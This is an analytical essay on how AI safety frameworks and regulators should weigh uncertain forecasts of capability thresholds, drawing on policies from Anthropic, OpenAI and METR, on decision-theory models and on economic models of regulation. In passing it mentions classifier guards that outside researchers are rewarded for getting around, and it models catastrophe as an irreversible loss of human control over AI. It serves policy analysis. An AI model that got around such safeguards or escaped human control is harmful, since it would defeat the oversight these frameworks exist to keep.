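# How governance frameworks should treat uncertain forecasts of AI capability milestones

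## Capability thresholds, forecasts and safety commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer or a regulator calls for stronger safety measures. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models began publishing such thresholds in 2023, in voluntary policies on catastrophic risk. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a policy and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Recurring concerns in the policies are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

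Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and then use it. Anthropic commits to maintaining several protections against this danger. Separate AI models, called classifier guards, screen users' inputs and the main model's outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions, and outside researchers earn rewards for finding ways around the guards. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the guards.

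*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats a capability threshold as a condition for going ahead with a risky activity. A developer may proceed if its model is below the threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safeguards are in place. The paper distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the usefulness of a capability threshold depends on how sound the reasoning is that links the capability to the harm.

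### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment attaches a safeguard to a capability threshold. It is a promise to apply the stated safeguard if the stated capability appears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, gave an early full statement of it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his formulation, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development if it needs time to get Y ready. A commitment's trigger is the event, measurement or expectation that brings it into force.

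Karnofsky's detailed example concerns a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the dangerous capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

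Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability is harder than writing a commitment about it. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar practical difficulties, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most testing, at least when Karnofsky wrote, used questions and tasks strictly easier than building a weapon. A model that fails an easy test very likely lacks the dangerous capability, so using easy tests did little harm as long as models failed them. A model that passes may or may not have the capability.

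Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was that people who disagreed about the future could support the same one, because a conditional promise can be sensible however likely or unlikely its condition is. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) pitched the idea both to those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to those who thought it too early to worry. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper makes the argument in terms of dates. People who expect models that can give weapons advice to arrive soon can support the commitment because it will bring safeguards soon, while those who expect such models in the distant future, or never, can support it because it will require little beyond running tests.

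This seems right, but it assumes that tests will promptly detect when the condition holds, though METR did add the proviso that evaluations be "sufficiently accurate". It also assumes that the safeguard will be ready when that happens.

### Why dates come back

Safeguards take time to build once someone has decided to build them, and Karnofsky recognized in 2024 that a company would have to plan around this lead time. A developer that expects the dangerous capability in N years needs to staff its security and safeguards teams now to be ready by then. Its internal timeline is its own estimate, often unpublished, of when its models will reach a given capability. A company therefore needs an internal timeline even if its commitment doesn't require anyone to agree on a date.

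The most demanding safeguards may take longer to put in place than any test's warning could allow. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, it cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing thresholds within two years that would call for protection against state-backed theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible path to that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

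Testing also happens at intervals. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts both computing power and better algorithms. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft screens its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Between tests a developer may train a larger model, and an existing model may gain abilities from fine-tuning, better prompting or new tools.

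A developer can allow for growth between tests by leaving a safety buffer, a margin between the level at which it acts and the level it judges dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If models become dangerous at level D, the tests would trigger action at D/6. In the worst case, a model is just under D/6 at one test, and the next test comes after fourfold growth, at about two-thirds of D. The developer would then act when effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching D.

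That scheme contains no dates, but judging whether a factor of 1.5 is enough means converting it into time, which requires a growth rate. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses, as an illustration, a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, the factor of 1.5 lasts a little over two months. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of progress, which in the same illustration means 81-fold growth in a year, it would last about five weeks. Either margin is enough for a developer willing to stop training when the alarm sounds, as the 2023 policy prescribed if safeguards were not ready. But a developer that intends to continue needs a margin as long as its lead time, and to choose one it must forecast how fast its models will improve.

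Relying on forecasts can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm means acting on a forecast of a milestone that arrives much later or not at all, and a miss means failing to act before a milestone arrives. In 2023, METR worried about tests that might "constantly sound false alarms". Forecasts carry the same risk, and their false alarms may take years to recognise.

A good leading indicator, meaning a measure that moves before the capability appears, would reduce both errors. A lagging indicator moves only after the underlying change. Anthropic's threshold for AI research gives an example of each. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The share of research work that AI already does should rise before the pace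 of progress does, so it leads. Benchmark scores of finished models lag, because a faster research process has to produce a model before anyone can score it. (Microsoft's policy uses "leading indicator assessment" in another sense, for a screening test that decides whether a model gets a deeper examination.)

### Measurements, inferences and forecasts

People arguing about thresholds often conflate three kinds of statement. A measurement describes how a current model performed on a particular test. An inference is a conclusion, drawn from such results, that a current model has crossed or may have crossed a threshold. A forecast is a claim about a model that does not exist yet.

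*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of its decisions in early 2025, includes a measurement, an inference and a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work (a measurement), and Anthropic concluded that the model was still sufficiently far below the threshold (an inference). From the pace of progress, the company forecast that later models would soon be near or over the threshold, and it decided to have stronger protections ready for its next top model. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the tests. Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and launched it under the stronger protections in May 2025 while testing continued. Anthropic prepared the protections because of a forecast, but the reason it gave for needing them at launch was mostly an inference about a model it already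 had. It explained that, under its policy at the time, the higher standard applied to any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

A month later, OpenAI gave a clearer example of a forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on current models that remained below that level, including o3.

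More testing can in principle settle an inference about an existing model, whereas a forecast can't be checked until the model it describes exists. In practice, testing has not always settled inferences either. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. More than nine months after the launch of Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The forecast made before the launch is therefore hard to score, because it is unclear whether the model crossed the threshold.

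### Four jobs for a forecast

The least demanding use of a forecast is to decide the order of preparations. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers some way behind the leaders. It includes a security roadmap with dates based on expected capability growth, and periodic forecasts to the chief executive and staff of when the early thresholds may be reached. A bad forecast used this way wastes effort but doesn't delay any product. The wasted effort can still matter. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's push to protect model weights drew attention away from duller security work that would have helped against many more threats.

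Developers can also use forecasts to decide how often to test. Under METR's template, a developer fits curves that relate computing power to test performance, estimates when its models will pass the early thresholds, and reviews the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. A company that thinks a threshold is close can test sooner at modest cost, and the next test will correct the forecast if it was wrong. But if a forecast leads the company to test later, it also delays the measurement that would reveal an error in the forecast.

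Forecasts matter more when they trigger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, called for hardened security once the company's models reached, "or are forecasted to reach", a high level of risk. Anthropic's AI research threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress. Under METR's template, a forecast could stop a training run. Before scaling up its leading model, the developer must argue that the next one will not cross any threshold without the matching safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

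The party making the forecast has a conflict of interest because it also bears the burden of the safeguard. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the capabilities that would have forced a pause under the old policy, but does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), report the same perverse incentive as one of the company's reasons for changing the policy. Both accounts concern judgements about whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Forecasts leave more room for discretion, so the pressure on forecasters is plausibly greater.

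The remaining use of a forecast is to relax a safeguard, by dropping or postponing it because the dangerous capability looks far away. If the capability arrives sooner than forecast, the safeguard will not be in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the stronger protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but that decision would rest on an inference about an existing model rather than a forecast.

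A forecast that the capability is near can also loosen a commitment. Anthropic's February 2026 revision was based partly on the expectation that the company might cross its higher thresholds within two years, too soon to build the required security. It was also based on the expectation that rivals would not stop and that the evidence of danger would stay ambiguous. Williams and Freund recount that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned the stricter security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, while keeping the protections it already had. Anthropic might have kept the commitment to pause if it had expected to reach the thresholds later.

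People still disagree about how much weight a forecast should carry in each of these uses, and about whether a developer's internal timeline should shape its own commitments or public rules. The evidence includes theory about the drawbacks of acting early or late, the texts of policies and laws, the record of past forecasts, and a few decisions at AI companies. It also includes the longer experience of energy, aviation and drug development, where planners have had to commit money and write rules before a technology was proven.

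## The costs of acting too early and too late

How confident a developer or regulator should be before acting on a forecast depends on the harm a mistake would cause. False alarms and misses cause different kinds of harm, largely to different people.

The most obvious cost of a false alarm is money. A developer pays for security staff, testing and safety classifiers long before it needs them, and computing power used for safety research can't serve customers. Users are also worse off if precautions delay a useful model or block legitimate questions about biology.

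Rules written early may also address the wrong threat. Some governance schemes apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which may make such thresholds less effective, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A bad rule can be hard to remove, so it may keep doing harm after the forecast that prompted it has proved wrong.

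A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to competitors that test less, and governments face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. If a less careful rival then reaches the capability threshold first, the delay may have increased the danger. This is a serious objection to holding back a model, but a much weaker one to preparing a safeguard while development continues.

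A false alarm also makes the next warning less believable. This harm is hard to measure, and it depends on what the developer originally claimed. If a capability doesn't arrive within a year, a developer who said it was certain to loses more credibility than one who gave it a one-in-ten chance.

Acting too late may do no harm, because a model could cross a weapons threshold without anyone who wants a weapon using it. The expected harm is therefore an average over many outcomes, most of them perhaps uneventful and a few catastrophic. Some of the losses are also permanent. A thief who copies a model's weights keeps them even if the developer later improves its security. A developer also cannot recall weights it has published, and users can remove safeguards from a published model more easily than from one that runs only on the developer's servers.

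### When to act on a probability

Suppose a developer must decide today whether to have a safeguard in place for the coming year, and the dangerous capability has probability p of arriving during that year. The developer loses C_early if it acts and the capability does not arrive, and C_late if it does not act and the capability does arrive. Both losses are measured against the best choice in hindsight, so a correct decision has zero loss.

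On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_early and not acting costs p × C_late. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_early / (C_early + C_late).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 10 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and to 75 percent if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss.

The probability that justifies acting therefore differs between safeguards, even for the same danger. Suppose that if the danger is real, either of two safeguards leaves society 100 units better off than doing nothing. If it is not real, drafting a security plan wastes 1 unit and pausing development wastes 50. Drafting the plan is then worthwhile above a probability of about 1 percent, and pausing only above about 33 percent. A 5 percent forecast justifies the plan but not the pause, so a forecast can be judged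 good enough to act on only once someone specifies the action.

A developer that acts on probabilities near 10 percent should expect about nine in ten of its alarms to be false, even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Outsiders will see this as a record of failure. Publishing the probability with the warning would help, though perhaps not much, because people tend to remember whether the event happened and forget the number.

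### When to be ready

Most developers that publish capability thresholds already accept that they will eventually need stronger safeguards, but they have to choose when to have them ready. Let T be the number of months until the capability arrives, and let F(t) be the probability that it has arrived by month t. The developer chooses d, the month in which its safeguard will be ready. Each month that the safeguard is ready before the capability arrives costs c_early, and each month that the capability exists without the safeguard costs c_late.

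Consider moving the readiness date back by one month. If the capability has not arrived by month d, which has probability 1 − F(d), the developer saves c_early. If it has arrived, which has probability F(d), the developer pays another c_late. Moving the date back is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger, and the best date is the one at which the two are equal:

F(d) = c_early / (c_early + c_late).

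Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many people will want one.

A forecast might put the median arrival time of a capability at 24 months. Arrival times can't be negative but can be very long, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. With a spread (sigma) of 0.6, it gives an 80 percent chance that the capability arrives between months 11 and 52. If each month late does nine times as much harm as each month early, the safeguard should be ready at the 10th percentile, which is 24 × e^(−1.28 × 0.6), or about 11 months. Work on a safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare should have started about a month ago.

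| Median arrival | Cost of a late month relative to an early one | Best readiness date | When to start, with a 12-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9 times | month 11 | one month ago |
| 48 months | 9 times | month 22 | in 10 months |
| 24 months | equal | month 24 | in 12 months |
| 48 months | equal | month 48 | in 36 months |

If the safeguard is ready at month 11, it is finished on average about 18 months before anyone needs it. But aiming for the median forecast date instead would more than double the total expected cost, because there would be a one-half chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard.

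A safeguard started today will be ready at the end of its lead time, so the developer should start today if the probability that the capability arrives within that time exceeds the cost fraction. The probability of arrival within 12 months is about 12 percent under the 24-month forecast, just above the 10 percent threshold, and about 1 percent under the 48-month forecast. The planner needs this probability, which a median alone does not provide.

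The shortcut also shows which disagreements between forecasters affect when to start. If acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, any median below about 26 months means starting now. The developer should therefore start now whether the median is 12 or 24 months, but can wait if it is 48. If the safeguard instead took 24 months to build, the developer should start now even with a median of 48 months. For the slowest safeguards, such as security against state-backed theft, fairly large differences between forecasts may not change the decision to begin.

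In this calculation, greater uncertainty is a reason to prepare sooner whenever being late costs more than being early. Widening the spread from 0.6 to 1.0 while keeping the 24-month median moves the best readiness date from month 11 to month 7. If the costs are equal, the spread does not affect the date. Uncertainty supports the common argument for waiting only if being early costs more.

Not every danger adds the same loss for each month without protection. A theft could happen in the first week, and a second unprotected month might then add little. If any gap in protection, however short, causes a fixed loss L, the developer should have the safeguard ready once the chance that the capability arrives in the coming month, given that it has not yet arrived, rises to c_early / L. Under the 24-month forecast, that chance is about 3 percent at month 12, so being ready by then is right if L equals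 the cost of having the safeguard about 31 months too early.

### The value of waiting

These rules treat the forecast as fixed, but a developer or regulator who waits may learn something. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry introduced what is now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. These economists were studying decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where a planner can wait a year and still develop the land but can't undo the development.

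Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment brought a closely related idea to a wide audience. A firm that faces an uncertain payoff and can't recover its investment should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before committing, because investing gives up the chance to learn first. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas are related.

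An example shows how this can overturn the yes-or-no rule. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a threat is real. Permanent regulation causes 2 units of harm if the threat is not real, and never regulating causes 8 if it is. The average harm is 1.4 units from regulating now and 2.4 from never regulating, so between those two choices the regulator should act. But suppose it can wait a year, find out for certain whether the threat is real, and then decide. If a year of exposure to a real threat causes 1 unit of harm, waiting causes only 0.3 on average and is the best of the three choices.

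Waiting loses this advantage if the year is dangerous or uninformative. If a year of exposure causes a loss of 5 units, the average loss from waiting is 1.5 units, and regulating now is slightly better. Waiting is also worse if exposure causes a loss of 1 unit but the regulator has only a one-in-five chance of learning the truth and acts anyway at the end of the year if it has learned nothing. The average loss from waiting is then 1.42 units. Anthropic's experience with biology tests is a reason to doubt that the year would be informative, since its long laboratory trial could not keep up with the release of stronger models.

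Option value is sometimes used to argue against regulation and sometimes to argue for precaution. It can support either, because both policy and harm can be irreversible. The OECD's standard example on the policy side is specialised equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. In AI, a safety law may be hard to repeal, a company that falls far behind may never catch up, and a developer can't take back stolen model weights. The option worth keeping is the one whose loss would do the most harm, and theory alone can't identify it.

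Climate economists have faced the same problem for longer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), which covers climate policy, explains that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning combined with fast tipping risks favours early action. It reports that, under realistic assumptions, the irreversibility of climate damage usually outweighs the value of waiting. AI looks closer to the case for early action because capabilities change within months and good evidence about harm can take longer. However, AI rules might give a less careful rival the lead, a risk that climate rules don't pose.

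The value of waiting also depends on where information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, waiting teaches them less. Developers learn much of what they know about the misuse of their models by watching people use them, which is an argument for limited releases over no release.

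A developer can also spend a little to learn while it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on companies considering whether to adopt AI, describes a pilot as a middle course between full deployment and doing nothing. At limited cost, the firm learns how the technology works in its own organisation and keeps the choice to deploy later. A developer could do the same with a safeguard by designing it, hiring the people and testing an early version. This work shortens the remaining lead time, so it is valuable even if it teaches the developer nothing about when the capability will arrive. Under the 24-month forecast, cutting the lead time from 12 months to 6 reduces the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready from about 12 percent to 1 percent, a reduction that few improvements in forecasting could match.

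*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also cites a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every staged decision is a real option. To hold one, a decision-maker must have a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A regulator with no legal power over AI companies doesn't hold an option just because it has postponed legislation.

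### Acting late, when control is harder

David Collingridge described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is expensive and slow.

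Control is lost partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how people and institutions adjust to a technology and how groups with an interest in keeping it form around it. With AI, customers build products on a model and investors pay for data centres in expectation of future sales. Waiting therefore improves the estimate of p but also makes it harder to act on. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, which fits the theory of option value.

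The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Leading AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, and major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations, warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

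The evidence dilemma is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't establish whether acting too early or too late is worse, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Governments can partly escape the dilemma by making evidence arrive sooner. They can require safety tests, disclosures and incident reports, and several have begun to. Such measures cost less than most restrictions on a model, are easier to reverse, and would give regulators more evidence about whether restrictions are necessary. But they would not be enough if the first clear evidence were a catastrophe.

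### Economic models of AI regulation

Economists have recently tried to calculate how fast society should adopt or develop AI when its dangers are uncertain. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that adoption should be gradual and should usually accelerate over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming.

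Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which the initial probability of an eventual disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever happen falls to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

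In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for damage grows with its productivity, and because faster growth makes a short delay less important to the value of the whole future. They call this a precautionary motive, and it appears even though the model's planner is risk-neutral. The result reverses for sectors in which the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

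The 40-year length of the model's adoption path should not carry much weight. At least 700 million people were already using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so adoption that gradual is no longer possible. The model also covers adoption across the economy, whereas a capability threshold usually governs the development and release of a few AI models. In the model, people learn nothing from using the technology and can't make it safer by working on it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the important parameters are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

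The result about private companies is probably more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage adopts too early, even if it shares the planner's beliefs. The same incentive delays safeguards. In the 24-month example, suppose the developer bears the whole cost of being early but only a tenth of the cost of being late. Being late then costs the developer slightly less than being early, and its best readiness date moves from month 11 to month 25. An outsider might conclude from this slow preparation that the developer expected the capability to arrive late, when in fact it prepared slowly because others would bear most of the cost of being late.

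In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a setting in which people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. A company decides how far to scale and cannot reverse that step. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator tightens or relaxes as information arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the range the model allows.

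The intuition is that the company stands to gain more from scaling up, or lose less, than society does. If even the company chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its restraint. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep following, which matters if companies expect regulators to back down. The regulator in this model needs its own beliefs about the danger, a way to measure how far the technology has scaled, and the power to enforce a hard cap, but it doesn't need to find out what the company privately believes.

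In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can keep two promises at once. The first is to hold the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The second is to delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months compared with full-speed development, because a rival might otherwise catch up. The unknown is how much protection safety research provides.

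The numbers in Gan's scenario come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. Without any protection, the final model's monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power, for a total of at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

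One policy that can reduce the risk of catastrophe and preserve most of the service's value is to do the safety research first and then follow the company's original development path. In the scenario, computing power grows fourfold in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. In the version with the smallest loss, the company spends 7.5 months on safety and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of service. In a version designed for less productive research, they lose 13 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These percentages depend on uncertain forecasts, including the assumption that everyone knows how long full-speed development would take.

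Gan separates the danger posed by an existing model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops the training while it lasts, but the danger from the existing model continues. Pausing after a miss is therefore less protective than it sounds.

In all three models, an unregulated company may go too fast, but none of them includes a rival that responds to the regulator. Acemoglu and Lensman include no foreign competitor, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a single company, and Gan represents the rival as a fixed deadline. The theory that favours going slowly therefore mostly leaves out the most important objection to acting early, which is that it lets someone less careful take the lead.

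### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the usual candidate for a rule that doesn't require probabilities. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Under stronger versions, an activity that might cause a catastrophe must stop until those who want to go ahead show that it is safe.

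The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Releasing an AI model might help someone build a weapon, but withholding it might let a less careful developer take the lead, or might delay research that would have prevented the next pandemic. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so the principle would forbid both.

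This objection seems correct for pauses, because both pausing and not pausing could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Choosing between them requires comparing how likely each catastrophe is, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The objection applies much less to preparing a safeguard. Hiring security engineers a year too soon wastes money, but it is hard to see how it could end in disaster. A principle that requires only avoiding catastrophe can therefore support preparation without contradiction.

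The Rio version is less open to the objection because it is less demanding. It allows action without scientific certainty, such as acting on a 10 percent chance when a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm. But judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" still means comparing those harms, which requires at least a rough probability.

### The cost ratio and the distribution

The relative cost of the two errors can't be derived from theory. A developer can estimate what a security team costs, but estimating the cost of acting too late means combining the chance that someone misuses the capability with the value of the lives that might be lost. If acting too late is 99 times as costly as acting too early, the probability required for action falls to 1 percent, and at 999 times it falls to 0.1 percent. A sufficiently bad catastrophe therefore seems to justify acting on almost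 any forecast. However, if acting also raises the chance of a catastrophe, for instance by giving a reckless rival the lead, then part of the catastrophe's cost counts against acting, and the ratio may shrink a great deal.

Theory cannot supply the distribution of arrival times either. When acting too late does much more harm than acting too early, the decision depends on the early tail of the forecast, which is the hardest part to check. It takes hundreds of resolved forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "10 percent" events happen 10 percent of the time from one whose events happen 5 percent of the time, and measurements of AI forecasting accuracy use far less evidence about any one capability.

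A planner can still set a readiness date when forecasters disagree. Suppose the 24-month and 48-month forecasts deserve equal weight. The rule requires averaging their probabilities, which gives month 14. Averaging their readiness dates would give month 17. The shorter forecast has more influence under the rule because it contributes nearly all of the chance of an early arrival.

One can also run the calculation backwards to find the cost ratio that would justify a decision. Under the 24-month forecast, starting a 12-month safeguard today is right if a late month costs at least seven times as much as an early one. Under the 48-month forecast, the figure is about 95. For a safeguard against biological weapons, many people who could not agree on an exact ratio would probably agree that it is above seven, but whether it is above 95 is much harder to say.

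## Arguments over using a developer's own timelines

Anyone who sets a readiness date needs a forecast of when the capability will arrive. The developer usually has the best information for making one, but it also has a financial stake in what investors and regulators believe. Supporters of giving developers' forecasts weight in governance tend to emphasize their better information, while opponents tend to emphasize their financial stake.

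### What developers can see

Developers work with models that nobody outside the company has used. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about such models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone left room for another reading, in which progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That reading no longer fits once the unreleased models are on the chart. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.)

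Some of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. METR saw training metrics, computing figures, scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Outsiders without that access have to extrapolate from released models.

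The gap between what developers and the public know about AI capabilities may grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, the same release delay hides a larger difference in ability between internal and public models. Companies may also delay longer, because preparing a model for release takes staff away from building its successor. Patel would bar companies from using a model to build the next one until that model has been public for 90 days. This would narrow the information gap, so outsiders would have less need to trust developers' accounts of how far ahead they are.

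Consistency is another reason to use internal timelines. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel laureates in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. A company that buys computing power based on that forecast should plan its security around the same dates, not around 2032.

One reply is that a company can sensibly invest in an unlikely outcome if the payoff is large, so its spending doesn't reveal which date it considers most likely. That is true, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. If a 20 percent chance justifies building a data centre, it may also justify a safeguard against a much larger loss. A company should use the same probability distribution for both decisions, though it may plan for different dates because the possible gains and losses differ.

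### Reasons to distrust the forecast

A short timeline helps a company raise money, because investors will pay more for a share of a technology two years away than for one twenty years away. A long timeline helps the company if a short one would require it to buy safeguards or hold back a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. A developer's motive to mislead makes its forecast weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

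A developer could also reach a convenient forecast without lying. The data scientist Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. If an obligation began when a developer expected the pace of progress to double, the developer could avoid it by adopting a defensible method that gives 1.4. It could also revise its forecast whenever it liked.

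Employees may make the same forecasting mistakes because they have chosen to work at a company that expects powerful AI, often own shares in it, and see the same internal results. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis from late 2025 of the company's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), judged that this had not happened, though it called the situation "somewhat complicated". Asking more employees would not have improved the prediction much if they all overestimated progress for the same reason.

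But outsiders have shared assumptions too. Mowshowitz reports that, before its investigation, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research extended a public trend to predict that by the end of 2026 AI would complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR's measurements had already put Claude Mythos Preview at that level or higher by the middle of the year. These are only a few cases, but they don't suggest that ignoring insiders would remove the bias.

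Publishing a forecast could also lead rivals to speed up. Haydn Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that competitors who learn when a training run will end might change their plans to beat that date. The evidence behind a forecast is usually more useful to them than the forecast itself, since it may reveal which research methods work.

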